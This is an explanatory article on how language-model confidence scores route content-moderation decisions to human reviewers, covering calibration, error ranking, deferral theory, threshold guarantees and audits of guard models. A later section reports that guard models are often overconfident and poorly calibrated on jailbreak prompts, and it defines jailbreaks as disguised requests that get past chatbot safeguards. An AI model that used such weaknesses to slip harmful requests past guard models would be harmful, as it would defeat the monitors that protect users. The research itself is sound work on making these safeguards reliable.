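# Language model confidence in content moderation and the routing of uncertain cases to human reviewers

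## What a confidence score is and how it is tested

Content moderation means deciding whether content breaks a set of rules and then acting on that decision, for example by leaving a post up, taking it down, or blocking a chatbot's reply. Large platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so they use software. Increasingly, that software is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can apply a policy written in ordinary prose.

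Language models that moderate content make mistakes, so a common remedy is to attach a confidence score to each verdict, usually a number between 0 and 1 that should express how likely the verdict is to be right. Software acts on the high-scoring verdicts automatically, and people review the rest. Reviewers can correct a wrong verdict with a low score, but one with a high score takes effect at once, and nobody looks at it unless a user complains. The design therefore depends on whether low scores mark the mistakes, which researchers have more than one way of measuring.

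### One post, from policy to decision

ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about social groups, includes the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." The sentence contains no slur or threat, but the dataset's human raters scored it as toxic. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several language models on about 1,400 items, including this one. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B did not.

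*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that could process such a post. The software prompts the model to give its verdict on whether the post breaks the policy as a single integer: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the policy's own definition doesn't settle the case. If the reply is malformed, the software repeats the prompt, up to three times. The sentence about schools could receive a 3, because a rule against "attacks on protected groups" may leave it unclear whether a call to exclude children counts as an attack.

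Along with the verdict, the software collects several signals of confidence, and a small statistical model combines them into one score, the estimated probability that the verdict is right. If the score is at or above a set threshold, the system acts on the verdict. Otherwise, it sends the post to a human reviewer, a step called escalation. Simpler designs skip the statistical model and compare a single signal with the threshold. Suppose the verdict is "yes" and the score is 0.80. The system would remove the post without human review if the threshold were 0.75, but would queue it for a reviewer if the threshold were 0.85.

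### Where the number comes from

Developers have three main ways to get a confidence signal out of a language model, and they differ in what access they need.

Token probability comes from the model's internal arithmetic. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Hu asks for the letter A if the content should be flagged and B if not. At the place where the letter stands, the software looks up the logits of those two tokens, ignores all others, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

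$$p(c_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of the token that stands for answer $c_i$, and the sum runs over the allowed answers. If the model put 60% of its probability on A, 15% on B and 25% on tokens that are not answers, the rescaled values would be 0.80 and 0.20, so the verdict would be A with a confidence of 0.80. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, apply the same formula to guard models, which are language models trained to label chatbot prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. The answer tokens are "safe" and "unsafe", or "yes" and "no", depending on the model.

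With two allowed answers, the confidence cannot fall below 0.5, because the verdict is whichever answer has the larger share. The rescaling discards the total probability the model gave to the allowed answers. A model that put 4% on A, 1% on B and 95% on something else would also get a confidence of 0.80. Bachar and colleagues therefore keep two versions of the signal, one over the four valid integers and one over the five most probable tokens, whatever those are.

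Verbalized confidence needs no access to logits. The prompt asks the model to state how sure it is, on a scale of 1 to 10 in Hu's tests and 0 to 100 in the Bachar pipeline, and the software divides the answer down to the range from 0 to 1. The result looks like a probability, but it is text. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, starts from this difference: the model's output is a string such as "Confidence: 80%", and nothing in ordinary training ties that string to how often the model is right. Hybrids exist too. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one in which the model begins to write a confidence of the form "0." and the software reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits instead of waiting for one of them. It then takes the average, counting each digit $d$ as the middle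 of its interval:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

A model torn equally between 8 and 9 gets 0.90.

Sampling agreement measures how often a model gives the same verdict when it is shown the same item several times, with some randomness in how it picks its tokens. Four "flag" verdicts in five give a score of 0.80. In a survey of these methods, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers. However, a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Five answers also take about five times as much computation as one, which matters when there are billions of items.

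Access to a model's outputs often determines which confidence signal can be used. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models in Hu's tests, is a reasoning model whose interface hides token probabilities, so Hu could record only its verdicts and its written statements of certainty. This is a drawback because, in the same tests, token probability separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than the other two signals did.

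### Posts on platforms, prompts and replies in chatbots

Researchers have studied these signals on platforms and in chatbots. On platforms, the items are posts and comments that people wrote for other people. In chatbots, a guard model checks the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies, reading each reply together with its prompt. Liu and colleagues note that chatbot conversations differ from the online posts that earlier moderation tools dealt with. A platform can also hold a post in a queue or remove it an hour later, whereas a guard model rejects a request or blocks a reply while the user waits, which leaves little time for a human to review it.

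Findings from one setting may not carry over to another. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) ran five open guard models on public comments from the Civil Comments dataset, each rated for toxicity by several people. He measured how often a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; chance would give 0.5. The guards that write out a safe-or-unsafe verdict scored between 0.57 and 0.72. Yadav attributes this to developers tuning guards to catch clear violations, whereas many of the comments are borderline rude. The comparison covers just 435 comments, but specialised toxicity classifiers scored 0.95 or more when their developers had trained them on this kind of comment, and that gap is too wide to be explained by the sample.

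Some tests mix content from platforms and chatbots. Hu's seven sources include prompts to chatbots, pairs of prompts and replies, statements about social groups, and descriptions of everyday actions that may be immoral. An average over all seven doesn't represent either setting, so the results for each source are a safer guide.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts that get 0.80, 80% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level. With $\hat{y}$ for the verdict, $y$ for the correct label and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence:

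$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

No test set has enough items at exactly 0.83 to check this directly. Researchers instead sort the verdicts into bins of equal width, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts in it that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

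$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{Acc}(B_m) - \text{Conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of verdicts in bin $m$, and $N$ the total number of verdicts. Because ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, it does not show whether a model is overconfident, with confidence above accuracy, or underconfident, with confidence below it.

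Calibration links a confidence threshold to an error rate. If calibration is perfect, automating only the verdicts scored at 0.80 or above keeps the error rate among them at 20% or less. This limit applies to the automated verdicts as a group and does not identify which of them are wrong.

### Error ranking

Error ranking is how well confidence scores place wrong verdicts below right ones. A moderation team with a fixed number of reviewers will send them the least confident verdicts, whatever the scores are. The team therefore needs the mistakes to be near the bottom of the list. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) treat ranking and calibration as separate tasks because, they argue, standard methods can adjust the scores once the order is good.

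Letting a model decide only the items it is confident about is called selective prediction, and two quantities describe how it performs. For a threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{verdicts with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{all verdicts}}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong verdicts with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{verdicts with confidence} \ge \tau}$$

Coverage is the share of items that the system decides automatically, and selective risk is the error rate on those items. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if confidence scores tend to be higher for correct decisions than for wrong ones. In a typical example from Geifman and colleagues, an image classifier was wrong on about 29% of all images but on only about 6% of the half it was most confident about. If its scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one,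 that half would have contained no errors.

To sum up the whole trade-off in one number, researchers use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Sort the verdicts from most to least confident, let $R_{(i)}$ be the error rate among the first $i$, and average:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the mean selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage, so lower is better. But AURC depends on both the quality of the ranking and the model's overall error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out for a different task, identifying molecules. A model that errs 4% of the time and ranks its verdicts at random has an AURC of about 0.04, while a model that errs 30% of the time and ranks them perfectly has a worse AURC of about 0.05. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract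 the lowest AURC possible at a given error rate and compare what remains.

### Ten verdicts, two signals

A confidence signal can be well calibrated without ranking right verdicts above wrong ones, or rank them perfectly while being poorly calibrated. In an invented example, a model judges ten posts and gets eight right. Signal A gives every verdict a confidence of 0.80. Signal B gives 0.99 to the eight right verdicts and 0.91 to the two wrong ones.

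| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.974 |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE with ten bins | 0 | 0.174 |
| Error rate left after people review the two lowest verdicts | 0.20 on average | 0 |
| AURC | 0.20 on average | 0.031 |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to review, because all ten verdicts have the same confidence. The software can only pick at random, so a reviewer with time for two posts would get both of the wrong ones about once in 45 tries. Signal B is overconfident by 17 points. All its values fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where average confidence is 0.974 and accuracy is 0.80. But the two errors have the lowest confidence, so reviewing the two lowest-ranked posts removes both. Signal B's AURC is 0.031, the lowest possible for ten verdicts with two errors. This is the average of the error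 rates among the top one, top two and so on up to all ten verdicts, which are zero for the first eight, then 1/9 and 2/10.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that good calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selective prediction. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than a missing ranking. A formula can reduce B's ECE by lowering its confidence scores without changing their order. But no formula that uses only the confidence score can give A a ranking, because equal scores will remain equal.

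A's scores are still useful because they show a manager that a fifth of the verdicts are wrong, which may be reason enough not to automate. B's scores can mislead. A manager who trusts them and sets the threshold at 0.90, expecting at most one error in ten, automates everything and gets two in ten. A useful threshold lies somewhere between 0.91 and 0.99, but someone has to check a labelled sample to find it. The ECE also depends on the number of bins. With twenty bins instead of ten, B's right and wrong verdicts fall into separate bins and its ECE rises from 0.174 to 0.190.

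Ties like A's are common. When a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, the share of answers that match the majority can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so thousands of posts end up with the same score. The AURC formula above assumes that no two scores are equal, so when many are, the result depends partly on how the software breaks the ties.

### What counts as a wrong verdict

All of these measures compare the model's verdict with a reference label chosen by people. In Civil Comments, each comment carries the share of raters who called it toxic, and it counts as toxic if that share is at least half. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, a model that passes it is marked wrong, even though four raters agree with the model. Yadav warns against reading this share as a probability of error, because a near-even split reflects a dispute about values, not a 50% chance that removing the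 comment is objectively mistaken.

A platform may instead prefer to use the ruling of whoever has authority over the policy as its reference. In Yadav's cost model, the reviewer's decision settles an escalated case because the reviewer has the authority to settle it, even if the item has no objectively right answer. Many datasets combine elements of a vote and a ruling. For the guard model *Granite Guardian* (2024), three people labelled each item independently under written guidelines, but the guidelines also required them to mark anything "unsafe by common-sense", which left part of the policy to each rater's judgment.

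Test designers can also simplify the problem by leaving out the hard cases. ToxiGen's raters scored statements from 1 to 5, and Hu counts 4 and 5 as violations, counts 1 and 2 as harmless, and drops the 3s. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the items that a review queue is meant to handle.

The choice of reference labels can change a signal's test results even when the model stays the same. Suppose the labels for the ten verdicts came from a majority vote, and a policy expert overrules the majority on one of the eight verdicts counted as correct. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and Signal A's ECE rises from 0 to 0.10. Signal B now has a wrong verdict at 0.99, so one of the eight automated verdicts is still wrong after people review the two posts it scored lowest.

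## The theory of when to hand a decision to a person

The right threshold for escalation depends on how much harm a mistake does and how much work a review takes. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out this trade-off for machines that read printed characters and can either guess at a smudged one or reject it. Chow gave a weight to each possible outcome (a correct reading, an error or a rejection) and looked for the design with the lowest expected weight. If an error has weight 1, a correct reading 0 and a rejection $c$, then guessing is better than rejecting only when the chance of error is below $c$. The machine should therefore answer when its confidence is above $1 - c$ and reject otherwise, a policy that later writers call Chow's rule.

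### Two kinds of mistake

Moderation needs a version with two error costs, because leaving up a threat and deleting a joke do different amounts of damage. Let $p$ be the probability that a post breaks the policy, $C_m$ the cost of missed harm, $C_w$ the cost of a wrong removal and $C_r$ the cost of a review. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

$$\text{keep: } p\,C_m \qquad \text{remove: } (1-p)\,C_w \qquad \text{review: } C_r$$

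Let $p$ be the probability that a post is harmful, and let $C_m$, $C_w$ and $C_r$ be the losses from missed harm, a wrong removal and a review. Keeping the post has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when $p < C_r/C_m$, and removing it has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when $p > 1 - C_r/C_w$. If the losses are 20 for missed harm, 5 for a wrong removal and 1 for a review, the thresholds are $1/20 = 0.05$ and $1 - 1/5 = 0.80$. The software should then keep posts below 0.05, remove posts above 0.80 and send the rest to a person.

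| Probability of a violation | Cost of keeping | Cost of removing | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 4.90 | 1 | Keep |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 1 | Review |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 | Review |
| 0.70 | 14.00 | 1.50 | 1 | Review |
| 0.90 | 18.00 | 0.50 | 1 | Remove |

Review saves the most at a 20% probability of harm, where keeping and removing the post both cost 4. If a review cost more than 4, no post would be worth reviewing. A design that gives priority to posts near 50% therefore sends reviewers the wrong ones first. A single confidence threshold cannot reproduce the rule, which requires 95% confidence to leave a post up but only 80% to take it down.

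Costs can also be calculated from thresholds, and *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives general formulas for doing so. A platform that keeps posts scored below 0.01 and removes those scored above 0.95 is acting as if missed harm cost as much as 100 reviews and a wrong removal as much as 20, whether or not anyone there chose those figures.

### When the probabilities have to be right

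Cost thresholds are fixed values of $p$, so they need calibrated probabilities. If a model gives 0.90 to a group of posts of which only 70% break the policy, the software removes them all at an expected cost of 1.50 each, when reviewing them would have cost 1. If 10% of the posts that score 0.02 are violations, keeping them has an expected cost of 2 each, twice the cost of a review.

A model's confidence does not have to match the true probability exactly everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold the true probability lies. A model that gives 0.99 to posts with an 85% chance of breaking the policy is badly overconfident, but the software would remove those posts with either number.

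*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that the exact probabilities are impossible to know in practice. It describes an older method that picks both thresholds by minimising total cost along the curve that relates correct flags to false alarms. In moderation, this would mean trying pairs of thresholds on labelled posts and calculating the total cost of each pair. The scores could then be on any scale, as long as posts with higher scores were more often violations.

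The problem is simpler for a team with fixed review capacity. If it can review 500 of the 10,000 posts that arrive each day, it only needs to find the 500 where review helps most, and it doesn't have to estimate what a review costs. Chow considered this version too, minimising errors for a given rejection rate. In a third version, the team sets a target error rate and automates as many items as it can within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that all three problems have the same form of solution: give each item the verdict with the lowest expected loss, then automate the items whose expected loss falls below a cutoff, which is the only part that differs between the problems. Any score that ranks the items in the same order as their expected loss is good enough, even if it is meaningless as a probability.

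When both mistakes are equally bad, that order is the order of confidence, and the team needs only a good ranking of errors. A lemma in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that rescaling the scores without reordering them leaves accuracy at each level of coverage unchanged. Some calibration methods, however, damage the order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns against histogram binning, a common method that replaces every score in a bin with the bin's average accuracy and so erases the ranking within the bin.

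Unequal costs bring back some of the need for calibration. With the costs above, keeping a post scored 0.10 has an expected cost of 2, and removing a post scored 0.65 has an expected cost of 1.75, so the first post should go to a reviewer before the second. If the model scores them 0.05 and 0.60 instead, the estimated costs become 1 and 2, and the second post goes first. The model still ranks the two posts correctly by their chance of breaking the policy, but comparing a possible missed harm with a possible wrong removal also depends on the size of the scores.

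### Reviewers who can be wrong

So far the reviewer has been infallible. If reviewers misjudge 10% of posts, harmful and harmless alike, a review costs the reviewer's time plus the expected damage from the reviewer's own mistakes:

$$1 + 0.10 \times 20p + 0.10 \times 5(1-p) = 1.5 + 1.5p$$

Comparing this with the cost of keeping and the cost of removing gives new thresholds, and the band of posts worth reviewing shrinks quickly.

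| Share of posts that reviewers misjudge | Keep below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.26 |

At 37.5% the band disappears, and review is never worthwhile. Even in the 10% row, the removal threshold moves a long way, because a reviewer who lets a real violation back onto the platform does 20 units of harm.

These figures still assume that reviewers are equally reliable on every post. Learning to defer, which trains a system to choose between model and person by who is likelier to be right on the item, drops that assumption. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed it for any system in which a model can either decide or pass the case to a person. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the system passes item $i$ on and 0 if the model decides, and let $\ell$ measure how bad a decision is. Training then minimises

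$$\sum_i \Bigl[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i, \hat{y}_i^{\text{model}}) + s_i\,\ell(y_i, \hat{y}_i^{\text{person}})\Bigr]$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer. Earlier work on the reject option had a constant in place of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the two objectives are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every item, as it would be for a reviewer who never errs. Otherwise the best choice can run against the model's own uncertainty. In their example, a model for detecting skin cancer does poorly on melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor does even worse on them, so the model should decide those cases despite its doubts.

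Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all mistakes cost the same. The system should escalate an item $x$ only if

$$\max_y P(Y = y \mid x) \;\le\; P(M = Y \mid x)$$

The left side is the model's chance of being right, assuming its probabilities are calibrated, and the right side is the chance that the person's answer $M$ matches the correct answer $Y$. When the two are equal, escalation takes up the reviewer's time without lowering the error rate. If the time for one review counts as equivalent to $c$ errors, escalation breaks even when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by $c$.

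Ranking by confidence can therefore send reviewers the wrong posts. Suppose the model is 55% sure about a post in coded slang and 75% sure about a sarcastic reply. Reviewers judge 56% of such slang posts correctly, because few of them know the code, but 95% of such replies, because they can read the surrounding thread. Routing by confidence sends the slang post first and gains one percentage point of accuracy, while sending the reply first would gain 20.

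To build such a system, a developer can train the classifier alone, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and escalate when the second model's estimate is higher than the classifier's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail. Suppose the posts fall into two groups, the reviewer is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier is too simple to fit both. Trained alone, the classifier fits both groups badly. A system trained as a whole could leave the larger group to the reviewer and fit the classifier only to the smaller one.

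Their own method treats "defer" as one more answer that the model can give. For each training item, the loss is

$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

Here $q_y$ is the model's probability for the correct answer, $q_{\text{defer}}$ is its probability for deferring, and the second term counts only if the person's answer $m$ was correct. Training therefore raises the probability of deferring on the kinds of items that the person gets right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss over all possible models gives the best rule. In tests that used deliberately simple models on synthetic data with two groups, a variant of the method beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

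The advantage of joint training was much smaller on moderation data. The researchers took 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and simulated reviewers whose reliability depended on whether a tweet appeared to be in African-American English. One simulated reviewer gave the correct label 75% of the time on those tweets and 90% of the time on others, and otherwise picked a label at random. Joint training was 92.9% accurate, compared with 92.4% for separate training and 93.2% for a router given the reviewer's true error rates.

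The same test also showed a disparity between dialects that overall accuracy hides. The classifier alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 0.226 higher than other harmless tweets. For a simulated reviewer who was equally reliable on both kinds of tweet, the gap was 0.03. When separately trained confidence scores determined whether the classifier or the reviewer judged each tweet, the gap rose to 0.449, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. Adding a fair reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee a fair system, because the routing determines which mistakes the reviewer can correct.

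Learning to defer also needs data that platforms may not have. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) uses content moderation as its example and describes training the system by comparing human workers' answers with the correct labels. Many platforms treat the reviewer's ruling as the correct label, so the reviewer is never counted as wrong and the method reduces to Chow's rule. To find out where reviewers err, a platform has to pay for a second, more authoritative judgement on a sample of the posts they have decided.

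### What a labelled sample can guarantee

When the probabilities are estimates, neither Chow's rule nor learning to defer guarantees a limit on the share of automated verdicts that are wrong. A platform can establish a limit by testing thresholds on labelled posts, but it has to allow for sampling error. If 4% of the verdicts above a threshold are wrong in the sample, the true rate could easily be 5%.

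Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allow for it with the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of seeing a certain number of errors at a given true error rate. If $k$ of the $n$ sampled verdicts above the threshold are wrong, the upper limit $b$ on the true error rate is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

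Promising an error rate of at most $b$ requires a sample of automated verdicts with so few errors that a true rate above $b$ would produce that few with a probability of less than $\delta$. For a threshold fixed in advance and $\delta = 0.05$, promising at most 5% takes 59 verdicts with no errors, or 500 with at most 16 errors (3.2%). Promising at most 1% takes at least 299 verdicts with no errors.

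Trying many thresholds also raises the chance that one passes by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv search about $\log_2 m$ thresholds for a sample of $m$ items and divide $\delta$ among them, which makes each test stricter. In one experiment they used about 5,000 labelled images, a target error rate of 1% and a $\delta$ of 0.001. The classifier was wrong on roughly 6.5% of all images. With the threshold the procedure chose, it decided 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores rank errors poorly, but then the procedure may have to leave most items to people.

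Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied the idea to language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. This task differs from moderation but also involves a verdict, a confidence score and a human label. Their procedure starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step, computing the binomial limit each time, until the limit exceeds the target. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of a dataset of summaries, using 500 labelled items and a target of 90% agreement with people.

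| Method for choosing the threshold | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Set it at 0.90, assuming perfect calibration | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Take the lowest one that meets the target on the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Use the binomial limit, with three models in sequence | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The first two rows use GPT-4-turbo alone, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the second row shows that a threshold tuned on a sample is unreliable without a margin for chance variation, since it missed the target in more than half of the runs. On a second dataset, of chatbot conversations, assuming perfect calibration did even worse, meeting an 85% target in one run out of a thousand, because the model was overconfident. The binomial method met that target in 91.0% of runs, in line with the 90% that Jung and colleagues had asked for, but it covered 63.2% of the items, which would leave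 more than a third for people.

Newer papers vary the procedure for setting the threshold. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also satisfies the error constraint on the sample, which excludes thresholds that pass by chance. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bounds the error rate on average over the labelled samples that a platform might have drawn. This guarantee is weaker for any one platform, because its sample may have produced a threshold that is too loose.

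All of these guarantees assume that the labelled items and the future items are random draws from the same source. This assumption is hard to meet in moderation, because the sample has to come from the stream of posts that the threshold will be applied to, and the labels have to follow the policy that will be in force. New slang, an election, a revised rule or a new version of the model can each make the assumption false. People who want to evade moderation also have a reason to write posts unlike those in the sample.

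Jung and colleagues tested one such change by setting the threshold on conversations with some chatbots and applying it to conversations with others. More than 90% of runs still met the target, but the shift was mild because the new conversations came from the same website and the same kinds of users. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes between rejecting an item because it is ambiguous and rejecting it because it is novel. A confidence threshold is meant to catch ambiguous items. A model can be very confident but wrong about a post unlike anything in its training data, and no labelled sample of older posts would reveal the mistake.

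Ordinary review work cannot supply the sample either, because reviewers see the posts that scored below the threshold and the guarantee concerns those above it. The platform has to pick some confident verdicts at random and have people check them, even though most of those checks will find nothing wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the error rate across all automated verdicts. If 2% of those verdicts concern posts in one dialect and the model gets 40% of them wrong, these errors add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate, which can still meet a 5% target.

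### Queues, and labels that train the model

Reviews take time, and harmful posts do damage while they wait. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) includes this delay in its model. It cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

In their model, time passes in short periods, and at most one post arrives in each. The software can identify a post's type, meaning features such as the words it contains, but not how harmful it is. Harm is a number, positive for harmful posts and negative for benign ones, and it varies among posts of the same type. The software immediately keeps or removes the new post, decides whether to add it to the review queue, and at the end of the period picks a waiting post for the reviewers. A wrong verdict does damage in every period until a reviewer reverses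 it or the post's lifetime ends, when people stop viewing it.

Lykouris and Weng find two faults in the usual two fixed thresholds on a post's expected harm. First, expected harm doesn't reflect how much harm varies among posts of one type. Suppose half the posts of type A have a harm of +1 and half have −1, while 10% of type B have +20 and 90% have −5. Type A averages zero and so looks like the borderline case. But if every post is kept, the average loss from wrong decisions is 0.5 per post for type A and 2 for type B. Removing every post loses at least as much for either type, so reviewing a type B post prevents four times as much loss on average. Second, fixed thresholds don't adjust to the queue, so posts keep being added when reviewers are overwhelmed and are held back when reviewers are idle.

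Their alternative, which they call BACID, admits a new post of type $k$ to the queue if

$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k > Q_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the expected loss per period under the better of the two automatic verdicts, $\ell_k$ is the post's lifetime, $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting, and $\beta$ is a weight that sets how much loss justifies a longer queue. The left side is a version of the quantity that Chow's rule compares with the penalty for a review. BACID replaces that penalty with the length of the queue, so the threshold for review rises when posts arrive faster than reviewers can handle them and falls as reviewers catch up.

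Lykouris and Weng measure a policy by its regret, the average loss per period beyond that of an idealised schedule with the same review capacity and full knowledge of future arrivals. If the platform relies only on the model or sends everything to people, regret can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post, $\ell_{\max}$. BACID's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, where $K$ is the number of types. If lifetimes are a hundred times longer, this bound is ten times larger, and no deterministic policy can improve on the square-root growth. Because these results describe growth and leave the constants unspecified, they cannot be used to predict how many errors a real platform would avoid.

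BACID requires information about how harm varies within each type of post. In practice, the software has to estimate this from reviewers' rulings, which it gets only for posts it sends for review. If it removes every post of some type without review, it never collects the labels that could show that the removals were wrong. A standard remedy, called optimism, assumes that an uncertain loss lies at the high end of its plausible range, so uncertain posts go to reviewers more often. Lykouris and Weng show that this isn't enough, because it counts only the benefit of a review for the post being reviewed, while the resulting label also improves decisions on every later post of the same type.

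The learning version of BACID therefore reserves some human review for posts whose labels would be informative. When the verdict on a type of post could still plausibly be wrong by a wide margin, the algorithm sends a post of that type to the front of the review queue. It sends only one such post at a time so that labelling does not use up the reviewers' capacity. Learning adds a term to the regret bound, but that term shrinks over time. Another version handles text, which has an enormous number of types, by pooling types that take similar time to review and estimating harm from shared features.

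These results depend on strong assumptions. Reviewers see the true harm of every post and always correct a wrong verdict, so the theory again leaves out the reviewer errors that learning to defer allows for. How long each type of post will attract viewers and how long it takes to review are known in advance. A post does the same damage in each period it is up, although real posts often get most of their views early, before a slow review can help much. The mix of incoming types can change over time, but the range of harm within a type cannot, so the theory doesn't cover a harmless phrase that becomes a slur. Any reviewer can also take any post, whereas a platform with plenty of English-speaking reviewers may still have a long queue of posts in Amharic.

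## Calibration audits of guard models

Thresholds based on costs need calibrated probabilities, but public tests show that guard models seldom provide them. Liu and colleagues audited nine guards from 2023 and 2024: three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of Nvidia's Aegis-Guard, two classifiers from HarmBench (a project that tests attacks on chatbots), MD-Judge and WildGuard. Six judge both prompts and replies, and the other three judge only replies. The researchers used twelve public datasets, reduced every label to safe or unsafe, and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins.

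### Nine guards on twelve datasets

Average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On replies, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for the HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2. ECE also differed widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 handwritten harmful prompts, but 33.8% on a dataset that OpenAI released for testing moderation tools.

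Many of the guards are overconfident. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, most confidence scores from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were between 90% and 100%. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones, so about 28% of its verdicts were wrong. A team that automated every verdict above 90% confidence would send few prompts to reviewers despite this error rate. However, Liu and colleagues found that both Aegis guards and MD-Judge were not overconfident.

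The audit also covered jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or alter a harmful request to get it past a chatbot's safeguards. ECE on these prompts ranged from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for Llama Guard, compared with 12.1% to 30.8% on the replies. ECE was high for short prompts too, so prompt length did not explain the poor calibration.

WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% and an F1 score of 92.8%, a combination that Liu and colleagues treat as a warning about reliability. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are right. An F1 of 92.8% is possible only if at least 86.6% of the verdicts are right, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. Most of the ECE, at least 21.5 points, must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their scores implied. With a fixed threshold, scores that are too low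 send correct verdicts to reviewers, which wastes their time but is less dangerous than confident mistakes.

### The same guard with different chatbots

A guard's calibration also depends on which chatbot wrote the replies. Liu and colleagues split the replies to jailbreaks by chatbot and computed ECE for each.

| Chatbot | Replies | Llama Guard 2 | HarmBench-Mistral | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
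| Qwen | 62 | 5.8% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 2 | 69 | 7.9% | 12.8% | 17.0% |
| Solar | 45 | 27.1% | 30.1% | 15.5% |
| Koala | 59 | 30.4% | 16.0% | 37.3% |
| Zephyr | 33 | 39.4% | 19.9% | 21.3% |

The samples are small, and ECE is never negative, so chance alone raises it. If a perfectly calibrated guard gave 33 verdicts a confidence of 0.80, its measured ECE would be nearly 6% on average, and higher if the scores were spread over several bins. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 5.8% to 39.4%, but the ranking of neighbouring rows is unreliable.

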